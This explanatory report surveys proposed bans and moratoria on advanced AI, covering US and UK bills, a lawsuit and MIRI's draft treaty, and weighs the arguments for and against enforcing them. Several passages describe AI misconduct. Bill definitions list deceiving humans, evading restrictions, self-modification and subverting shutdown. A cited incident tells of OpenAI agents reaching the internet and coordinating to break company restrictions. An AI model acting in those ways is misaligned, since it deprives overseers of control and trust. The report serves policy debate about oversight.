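# Enforcing a ban on deploying advanced AI, and the risks of a sudden release when the ban ends

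## What a deployment ban would forbid and which bans have been proposed

A deployment ban on advanced AI is a law that forbids companies from releasing AI systems above some level of capability. Stricter versions also forbid building such systems or using them internally. The idea appeared in an open letter in 2023, then in bills in the US Senate and the UK Parliament, and in November 2026 in a lawsuit in San Francisco.

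Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Several mention superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human ability across most kinds of cognitive work, though each bill defines it differently. A ban here means any legal prohibition, and a moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. People disagree over whether a government could enforce these laws. They also disagree over ending a moratorium, because companies might use the time to improve their models and then release everything at once.

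### From training to release

A frontier model consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters, and the software that runs them. The parameters start out random. The developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data while a program adjusts the parameters in tiny steps until the model predicts that data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, write code or carry out long tasks. Training uses thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for weeks or months.

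Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers estimate it at about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a fragment of one) of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or roughly 10²⁵. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 29 days to train it.

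Legislators have adopted compute thresholds, which are legal limits or triggers set at a stated number of training operations. A developer can work out this number before a training run begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. However, thresholds measure the compute used in training, not the capability that results. As methods improve, algorithmic efficiency (the capability gained from a given amount of compute) rises, so a fixed threshold will allow more capable models over time.

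Once a model works, the developer's staff can use it for real work, such as writing code or doing AI research, without the company releasing it. This is called internal deployment. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, calls AI research an especially consequential field to watch for this kind of help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (Reason, 2026). At its extreme, this process is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors.

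External deployment comes last, when the company offers the model to outsiders as a product, through a programming interface that other software can call, or as a download. With a product or an interface, the parameters stay on machines the company controls, so it can restrict the model or switch it off. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download, copy and run it, and no later order from a court or a regulator will bring the copies back.

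### Where a law can take hold

A government can intervene at any of these steps, or earlier, when a builder starts work on a data centre, and where it intervenes determines what stays legal.

A ban on release forbids only external deployment. Companies may still train models, use them internally, and keep finished ones in reserve. Officials would easily notice a public launch, but this type of ban also leaves the most room for an overhang. An overhang is the unused potential (chips, methods or finished models) that builds up during a ban and that companies can use at once when it ends.

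A ban on training prohibits making new models above some threshold, often one based on compute. Existing models can still be sold and used, and researchers can keep looking for better methods with training runs below the threshold. A ban on research would forbid those experiments but leave existing products alone. It would have to define which small experiments, and even which ideas, are forbidden, and none of the proposals described here is purely a research ban. Drafters can instead include a research exemption, which allows otherwise forbidden activity if it counts as research.

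A ban on new data centres would limit the supply of compute. It would still be legal to train, use and sell any model, as long as the work fits on existing hardware.

Real bills mix these. They also overlap with pacing, which means slowing capability gains through rules on testing, waiting periods and approval, without a general halt. The legislative outline that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November 2026 is an example of pacing.

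### Two appeals without legal force

In March 2023 more than 1,000 business leaders, scientists and researchers, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The proposal covered only training, so GPT-4 itself would have stayed on sale, and it carried no penalty. The laboratories did not pause. The findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quote the letter at length.

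Those findings also quote the October 2025 statement, whose supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signers sought a narrower prohibition, on developing superintelligence, which would not cover ordinary frontier models. It would stay in place until there was broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. Unlike a six-month pause, this prohibition would have no fixed end date, and the statement names no body to decide when its conditions have been met.

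### Three bills in the US Senate

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senator Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, is the closest of the American bills to a pure ban on release. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme with classified evaluations and "red teams", groups of testers who attack a system as a skilled adversary would. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and parameters. Nobody could deploy an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying. According to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket, the bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though the Secretary of Energy could write a different definition if Congress approved it.

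The bill is milder than its description as a ban suggests, for two reasons. First, it defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody, which includes open-weight release but excludes internal deployment. A company could therefore use an advanced model for its own research indefinitely, though it would still have to participate in the government's tests, because the definition of a covered developer includes anyone who has taken steps to start a training run. Second, the only condition for deployment in the bill as written is participation in the tests, so a developer who cooperates may release a system even if the testers find it dangerous.

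A developer that avoids the tests, or releases a system without them, would be fined at least $1,000,000 a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The prohibition has no end date, but it depends on participation in the programme and would presumably lose its effect when the programme ends. S. 2938 treats superintelligence only as a subject of study. The department would assess whether AI systems could reach it and propose ways to prevent or manage that, potentially including nationalization.

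On March 25, 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, instead proposed a moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centres, S. 4214, which would start on the day of enactment. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented it as a way to buy time for strong federal guardrails, as Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The bill defines an AI data centre as any site, under a single owner or operator, used to develop or run AI models at scale. The definition also covers sites above 20 megawatts, about the average draw of 16,000 American homes, if they have liquid cooling or can deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single rack of servers. Existing data centres could keep operating, and developers could still train and release any model on them.

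The S. 4214 moratorium on data centre construction would end only if Congress passed one or more laws that met several conditions, and one of those laws expressly terminated it. The laws would have to provide for a licensing system in which the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release. They would also have to prevent job displacement, share the industry's wealth with the public, and keep new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. Communities would need the power to refuse a data centre.

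The bill contains no fine and no prison term. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance. The Secretary of Commerce would have to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. This would keep construction from moving to those countries, at least while the builders need American chips.

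The third bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), is by far the most sweeping. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill would permanently ban some systems and temporarily pause others.

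The permanent ban applies to superintelligence, defined as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had a wider first definition that included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could "easily" modify to do so.

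The ban also covers systems well short of superintelligence. The drafters define a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and they list six. The first, which Reason quotes, is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more:

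- giving "uplift", or practical help, to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The September 3 press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, listed subverting shutdown commands among the abilities to be banned. The sponsors introduced the bill three weeks later. Any one of the listed abilities would make a system illegal under the bill. The sponsors have said that current models can hack and can automate research, so *Reason* concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that frontier companies already have. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

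The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with such a trait, "either internally or externally". Those four verbs and that phrase are the main difference between S. 5493 and S. 2938. A company that used a forbidden model only for its own research would break the law. So would a company that had trained the model before enactment and still kept the file, if "possess" has its ordinary meaning. An investor who only funded such a system could also be liable, at least on paper.

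The temporary pause applies to advanced systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley bill. As Stan describes it, the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Because there is no fixed end date, a president could lengthen the pause by leaving posts empty or shorten it by speeding up the hiring and rulemaking.

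After the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. The sponsors also want the new agency to monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the restrictions.

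Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to the Associated Press (*Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, ABC News, 2026). Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Both reckless and intentional violations would be crimes. The sponsors' summary also includes a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forcibly dissolving a company. The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, using export controls as one tool.

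### The British bill and the California lawsuit

The UK proposal, reported in September 2026, is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Its definition is based on state security, whereas the American sponsors start from a comparison with human minds. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill is aimed at systems that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because they can displace, circumvent or subvert the human authorities in charge. It would create criminal offences to enforce a ban on developing these systems, punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and would provide for monitoring and curbing their precursors. Ministers would also have to seek a worldwide ban on developing, deploying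 and operating such systems.

Campaigners have also gone to court. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking a halt to further development of the most advanced models ("OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development", Claims Journal, November 2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. A lawsuit needs no new statute, but an order against those five defendants would ordinarily leave other developers free to continue.

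None of these measures was in force in early December 2026. Private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law in Britain, because they lack parliamentary time and government support. In Washington, Hawley's bill and the data centre moratorium went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Associated Press considered S. 5493 unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. All three bills lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Casar is already aiming for a narrower "skinny bill" in the new session, which would ban only recursive self-improvement and which he thinks might win some Republican votes. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to S. 5493, but Reason notes that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

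## The case that a ban can be enforced and kept in place

The sponsors of these bills assume that a government could enforce a ban. The most detailed defence of that assumption is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned mainly with the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, wants a similar treaty. Sanders and Casar want the United States to stop first and seek agreements with other countries as it does so.

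Between them, these supporters rely on four premises: superintelligent systems could be catastrophic, the inputs needed to build them are scarce and visible, few people have the necessary skills, and governments have contained dangerous technologies before.

### Why supporters think a ban could work

The argument about catastrophe starts with training, which gives developers no dependable way to choose a model's goals or check what they are. Companies still cannot reliably stop their models from lying to users or from giving forbidden answers to cleverly worded requests. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems with systems that could resist correction, but their argument does not require certainty. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every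 task. Most respondents gave lower odds, and all of these figures are opinions. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% risk would be intolerable, since governments already regulate nuclear plants against risks hundreds of times less likely.

In a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Sanders and Casar cite an incident that came to light in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got on to the internet by themselves, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors add that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to stop or pause if their models outran their safeguards, but that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. ControlAI makes a similar complaint in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026), which points out that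 OpenAI admitted it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models and, according to the Financial Times, had dismantled the team that assesses such dangers. These cases are good evidence that voluntary promises are weak, but much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because people did regain control.

The second premise is that a few companies supply most of the hardware for advanced AI, and that large data centres can be detected. Miotti (2026) explains in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs, and most leading chip designs come from NVIDIA. The data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of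 one in the United Arab Emirates.

However, small data centers are harder to detect than large ones. Scher and colleagues count chips in units of NVIDIA's H100, which draws about 700 watts. A site with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts before cooling and is hard to hide. Intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000, but finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that China is developing its own chip supply chain and that smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into the country. Miotti thinks better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years, so he wants a treaty soon.

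As for skills, Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in publications on six leading model families and got 2,708. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Only hundreds of these may be critical. David Luan, who ran an Amazon research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge budget to build a frontier model. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, so more people could do this work if it became easier.

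The evidence for the historical premise is the most mixed. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great powers scrapped dozens of large warships. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a numerical limit much like a compute threshold. The START treaty of 1991 led them to retire thousands of warheads, with hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too. Miotti notes that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945, but the nuclear powers held back from using weapons they kept, whereas a superintelligence treaty would have to prevent even one superintelligence from being built. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier MIRI research agenda, Barnett and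 Scher (2025) acknowledge that most of the technologies governments have restricted offered modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will be extremely useful, economically and militarily, right up to the point where development has to stop.

### How the draft agreement would work

The United States and China would found the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could admit some of them as members. A technical body would run the chip registers, approve training and propose new limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

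The main limits apply to training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developer submits code and data in advance; US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve; only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Illegal, unless the technical body makes an exception, for example for medical or self-driving systems |
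| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Illegal |

The limit of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the threshold for the pause in S. 5493 and a hundredth of the one in Hawley's bill. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using these models. Many are open-weight, and the lower limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

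The chip rule covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this number to fit the training limits. At realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore do some medium-sized training without permission, but an illegal frontier run would be impractically slow.

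Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register, which it would then update at least every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Companies could keep their chips and run existing models on them, as long as inspectors and instruments could confirm that nobody was using them for illegal training. Otherwise the chips would have to be switched off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site.

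This focus on training is now the draft treaty's weakest point. Scher and colleagues placed few limits on existing models because, in August 2025, they saw no clear sign that using them would do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of its own development, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive checks. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI assistance explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that AI has reached that point or is close to it. A treaty signed now would probably need closer monitoring than the one drafted in 2025. The premise about scarce skills is also weaker if models can do part of the researchers' work.

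Limits on compute would also fail without limits on research. The draft uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate it would fall 81-fold in four years, so a training run of about 1.2 × 10²² operations could match one that once took 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s could finish the smaller run in nine days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold by itself.

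The agreement would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Officials would class each restricted topic as controlled (allowed under monitoring) or prohibited. Nobody could fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Governments would check compliance partly through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers.

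The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent for this in American law. It treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The courts have not settled whether the US Constitution permits that. A 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* could have settled the question, but the government dropped it.

Countries that stayed out generally could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members could buy both, though equipment sales would need the council's consent. This would give hesitant governments a reason to join, at least while they depend on foreign chips.

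A government that suspected a violation could demand an explanation within five days. If that didn't settle the matter, the council could call an inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council could also require extra monitoring, call for sanctions or make a country give up hardware. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions" against a member, a non-member or a country that had left. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacking state would have to publish its purpose and its conditions for stopping, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as precedents.

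These measures would be easier to apply to a small country than to the two founders, China and the United States. Either founder could veto an inspection of a suspect site on its own territory, because such inspections require consensus on the council. The drafters respond that each founder would verify the other's compliance itself, using its intelligence services and full access to the technical body's data. But if one caught the other cheating, its strongest remedy would be to attack a nuclear power.

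The agreement has no expiry date. Any formal amendment would need the consent of both founding countries, so a brief political shift in one of them should not be enough to weaken the limits. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its AI clusters and chip-making equipment. The drafters found no earlier treaty with exit terms this strict, and they admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea.

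They leave the conditions for ending the restrictions open to negotiation. Their suggestions include a research field that has succeeded for years in making AI systems follow human intentions, wide agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. A single, globally monitored project would then develop the technology cautiously. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for decades. In the meantime, the world would forgo useful AI and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could expose secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers over researchers and data centres. The authors accept these drawbacks because they expect that, on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence, if anyone did.

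### Preparing to halt before deciding to

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Barnett and Scher had made a smaller request in May 2025, asking governments to build an "Off Switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide) and to decide later whether to use it.

If officials wait for an emergency, they will have to locate the chips, settle who can order a shutdown and negotiate with other countries while the danger grows. They could do much of that work now. The Off Switch might have several levels, from halting one kind of activity to a full moratorium, and a first version might cover only the United States. Someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction might still want the switch as a defence against terrorists or a model that has escaped from its developer. *An international treaty to implement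 a global compute cap* (2023), which Miotti co-wrote, contains a similar provision under which member states would build and test the infrastructure for a rapid halt in advance.

The US government has already shown that it can get a model switched off. According to Miotti, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and the company had to disable both. But this was an easy case, because the models belonged to one American company and were on machines it controlled.

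Barnett and Scher describe a halt in three stages. Governments would first deal with any immediate emergency. They would then impose a short pause of months or years while they prepared a moratorium that could last for decades. The United States might pause alone at first to gain time for negotiations and show other countries that it was serious. If the US lead were small, China would have to pause at the same time.

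Much of this remains to be designed. The agenda lists about 400 research questions, including how the Off Switch would work in detail and when to use it, since a false alarm would be expensive and a late decision could be useless. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

Barnett and Scher would have developers resume only when the field had "justified confidence" that they could do so without catastrophic risk. They mention a joint international project, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, as one way to restart, but otherwise leave the question to the future. In their table of advantages and drawbacks, they call the halt "not a complete strategy".

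### Whether the United States and China would join

The plan depends on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had a chance to start on an agreement in September 2026, when Xi came to Washington for their second summit of the year. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits that included a ban on superintelligence. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more modest agreement on basic inspections and safety standards, Roll Call reported.

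Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety and to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that the two sides would discuss a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. They did not agree to limit training, register chips or allow inspections. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments". AP's *Takeaways from Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported that the biggest policy announcement was a two-month extension of a trade truce.

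Some analysts still considered the AI channel the most important result of the visit, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). The draft agreement gives some support to that view. It outlines a gradual path that starts with joint declarations, continues with secure communication between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and only later reaches binding limits. The summit fits the early part of that path, but the path has no dates, and talks can go on for years without reaching the next step.

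Supporters reply that neither government has to trust the other, because each has its own reason to fear losing control. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building something that could overpower its security forces. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page in the online companion to two MIRI researchers' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument about reluctant states: "They don't want to die either." It concedes that a reckless government might take the risk if it thought the odds were reasonable.

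That concession points to the real disagreement, which is over whether the first to build superintelligence will control it. If leaders believe the first builder will, joining a treaty means giving up an enormous prize, and each will be tempted to cheat. If they believe nobody will control it, they will see cheating as dangerous to themselves as well, and the treaty becomes much easier to keep. Xi publicly called for AI to remain "under human control", which is at least compatible with the second belief but commits China to nothing. Trump expressed the first belief when he told the UN General Assembly that week, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," and he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Judging by the summit, American membership is currently out of reach, and China's position is untested.

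The president's view may not represent opinion across Washington. Miotti notes that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama, both supported the 2025 call for a prohibition. Casar rejects the demand from some in the technology industry for a treaty before any mandatory pause at home. He told reporters that no other industry gets to set its own rules based on its own tolerance for risk.

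This is a fair argument for regulating American companies, but it doesn't solve the problem of timing. The START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation, while an American pause might provide six months. The talks would have to go far faster, or China would have to stop early too. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues published a full text, so that negotiators would have one ready if leaders changed their minds.

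## The case that a ban would fail or do more harm than good

Opponents of a ban argue that the first country to stop may find that no others follow. They also object that enforcement would require dangerous powers, that a temporary ban might never end, and that people would lose large benefits while it lasted.

Much of this case dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was new and most people knew AI as a chatbot. That year Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit, hosted an online debate about an AI pause. *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023) reports that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous but that they disagreed about whether a pause would make things better or worse. The objections raised in the debate therefore do not depend on dismissing the danger, as President Trump did in September 2026 when he called it a "hoax".

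### Rivals would carry on

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose compared the ideal pause that campaigners want with the one governments would probably adopt. The ideal pause would bind every country able to develop powerful AI. She thought such an agreement highly unlikely, because any government could gain enormous economic and military advantages by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing development in secret.

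A realistic pause would cover only some Western countries. Illegal laboratories there would rent computers abroad, and the least cautious researchers would work for foreign laboratories, perhaps remotely. Governments outside the pause would try to attract investment to get ahead. The most careful developers would obey and fall behind. These were predictions, but chip smuggling into China since then makes the prediction about evasion more believable.

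Trump put the argument more bluntly. He wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). A week later he told the UN General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, Roll Call reported.

If the lead is that large, the argument against a short pause is weaker. Alexander describes a "surgical pause", in which the leading country stops just before AI becomes dangerous and resumes just before its rival catches up. With a two-year lead, it could stop for almost two years. With the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimate, the pause would have to be much shorter, and the country might misjudge both its lead and when AI becomes dangerous.

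Campaigners reply that almost nobody wants one country to pause alone. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a post on the same blog as Alexander's account, quotes PauseAI, the biggest activist group in the field, which asks mainly for a pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. This is a good defense of a treaty but not of S. 5493, because the bill would start the American pause at once, while officials were still seeking agreements abroad.

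Most signs from other governments suggest that an agreement would be hard to reach. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development on September 12, 2026, Chinese state media described the idea as an American containment strategy, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). Trump and Chinese state media each suspect that a slowdown would favor the other's country, and these suspicions make an agreement harder whether or not they are correct. Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries urged binding safety measures before the General Assembly, but the United States and China abstained, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026).

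The US and China have cooperated on something smaller. In September they agreed on a channel for AI incidents but left open which incidents would justify using it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries would keep competing but would share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests might one day help inspectors, but neither government has yet agreed to give up any capability.

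The leading laboratories' position has changed since Belrose wrote. They ignored the call for a pause in 2023, but in 2026 Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all supported slower development, even though it would handicap their companies. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as ABC News reported. But they want pacing instead of a ban, and Altman also asked the government for help with international coordination, so he evidently still worries about rivals.

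### Enforcement would be too weak or too strong

*The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, published in 2023 by the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that a US moratorium would be almost unenforceable. Officials lack the staff and technical means to check compliance, so they would have to rely on companies and universities to certify themselves, and nobody has a complete list of these organisations. Violations would be nearly impossible to detect unless a whistleblower came forward. Unlike uranium and centrifuges, which are scarce and have few uses, data and computing power are easy to obtain and have countless legal uses.

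This describes a small cluster much better than a modern frontier data centre, which is hard to hide from satellites. Brookings' worry about definitions has held up better. Brookings asked how a law would measure a system's size, and whether it would cover methods that let smaller systems do the same work. Improvements in algorithmic efficiency have made the second question more pressing.

Brookings also wrote that no federal or state agency had clear authority to stop the training of large models, and that the First Amendment might give companies a right to train on data they had obtained lawfully, though no court had tested that argument. An act of Congress such as S. 5493 could provide the authority, but it could not settle the constitutional question, and companies would presumably sue.

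Belrose and Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate (not the Barnett who co-wrote MIRI's research agenda), were more afraid of successful enforcement. Barnett pointed out that the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so even if an international ban raised the cost of chips by 1,000%, further progress in hardware could cancel the increase in about a decade. Better training methods would reduce the cost of training further. Many of them come from small experiments and published papers, so governments would have to police what researchers write.

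Barnett also cited an estimate of the human brain's computing power, which suggests that developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations. In 2023 that much compute cost around $1 million. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets its ceiling at the same number of operations, and its inspections and limits on publishing suggest that Barnett's concern about intrusive controls was reasonable. He doubted that governments could resist the temptation to defect, since they have failed to eliminate tax havens, where the gains are far smaller. He concluded that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades might require a global police state, though he called this uncertain.

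Belrose thought the institutions needed for a global pause would make permanent tyranny unacceptably likely. She also feared war, and quoted MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for governments to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. The draft treaty's "Protective Actions" include such strikes.

David Manheim, who supported a form of regulatory pause, replied in the comments on Belrose's essay that people had raised the same alarm about plans to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, yet those weapons were "mostly well contained" and no world government out of *1984* appeared. He added that he was first asking governments to monitor compute and enforce existing laws, and that these immediate steps were not a pause. Elsewhere in the debate, he cited the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning as successes.

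Another commenter, Gerald Monroe, drew the opposite lesson from nuclear history, because many countries did build the bomb. According to Alexander, Manheim later conceded that a full moratorium would be harder than his nuclear comparison had suggested, though he still thought it possible. The nuclear record partly supports both men. Inspections and export controls slowed the spread of the bomb without producing a tyranny, but they did not stop every determined state. It also helped that uranium enrichment stayed difficult. If training AI keeps getting cheaper, the comparison will be more useful for the first decade of a ban than for the fourth.

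Alexander considers it "silly" to worry about a world dictatorship. He thinks the usual problems with treaties are that countries do not sign them or that they do not work. He also thinks voters who dislike AI would abandon a ban once it interfered with their laptops and gaming computers. These weaknesses would make tyranny less likely, but also make a long ban harder to sustain.

Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, has called for an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. He wants Washington to negotiate joint safety principles with China and other powers, which is far less than a ban. The original treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, but a treaty against superintelligence would have to bind the leading powers first.

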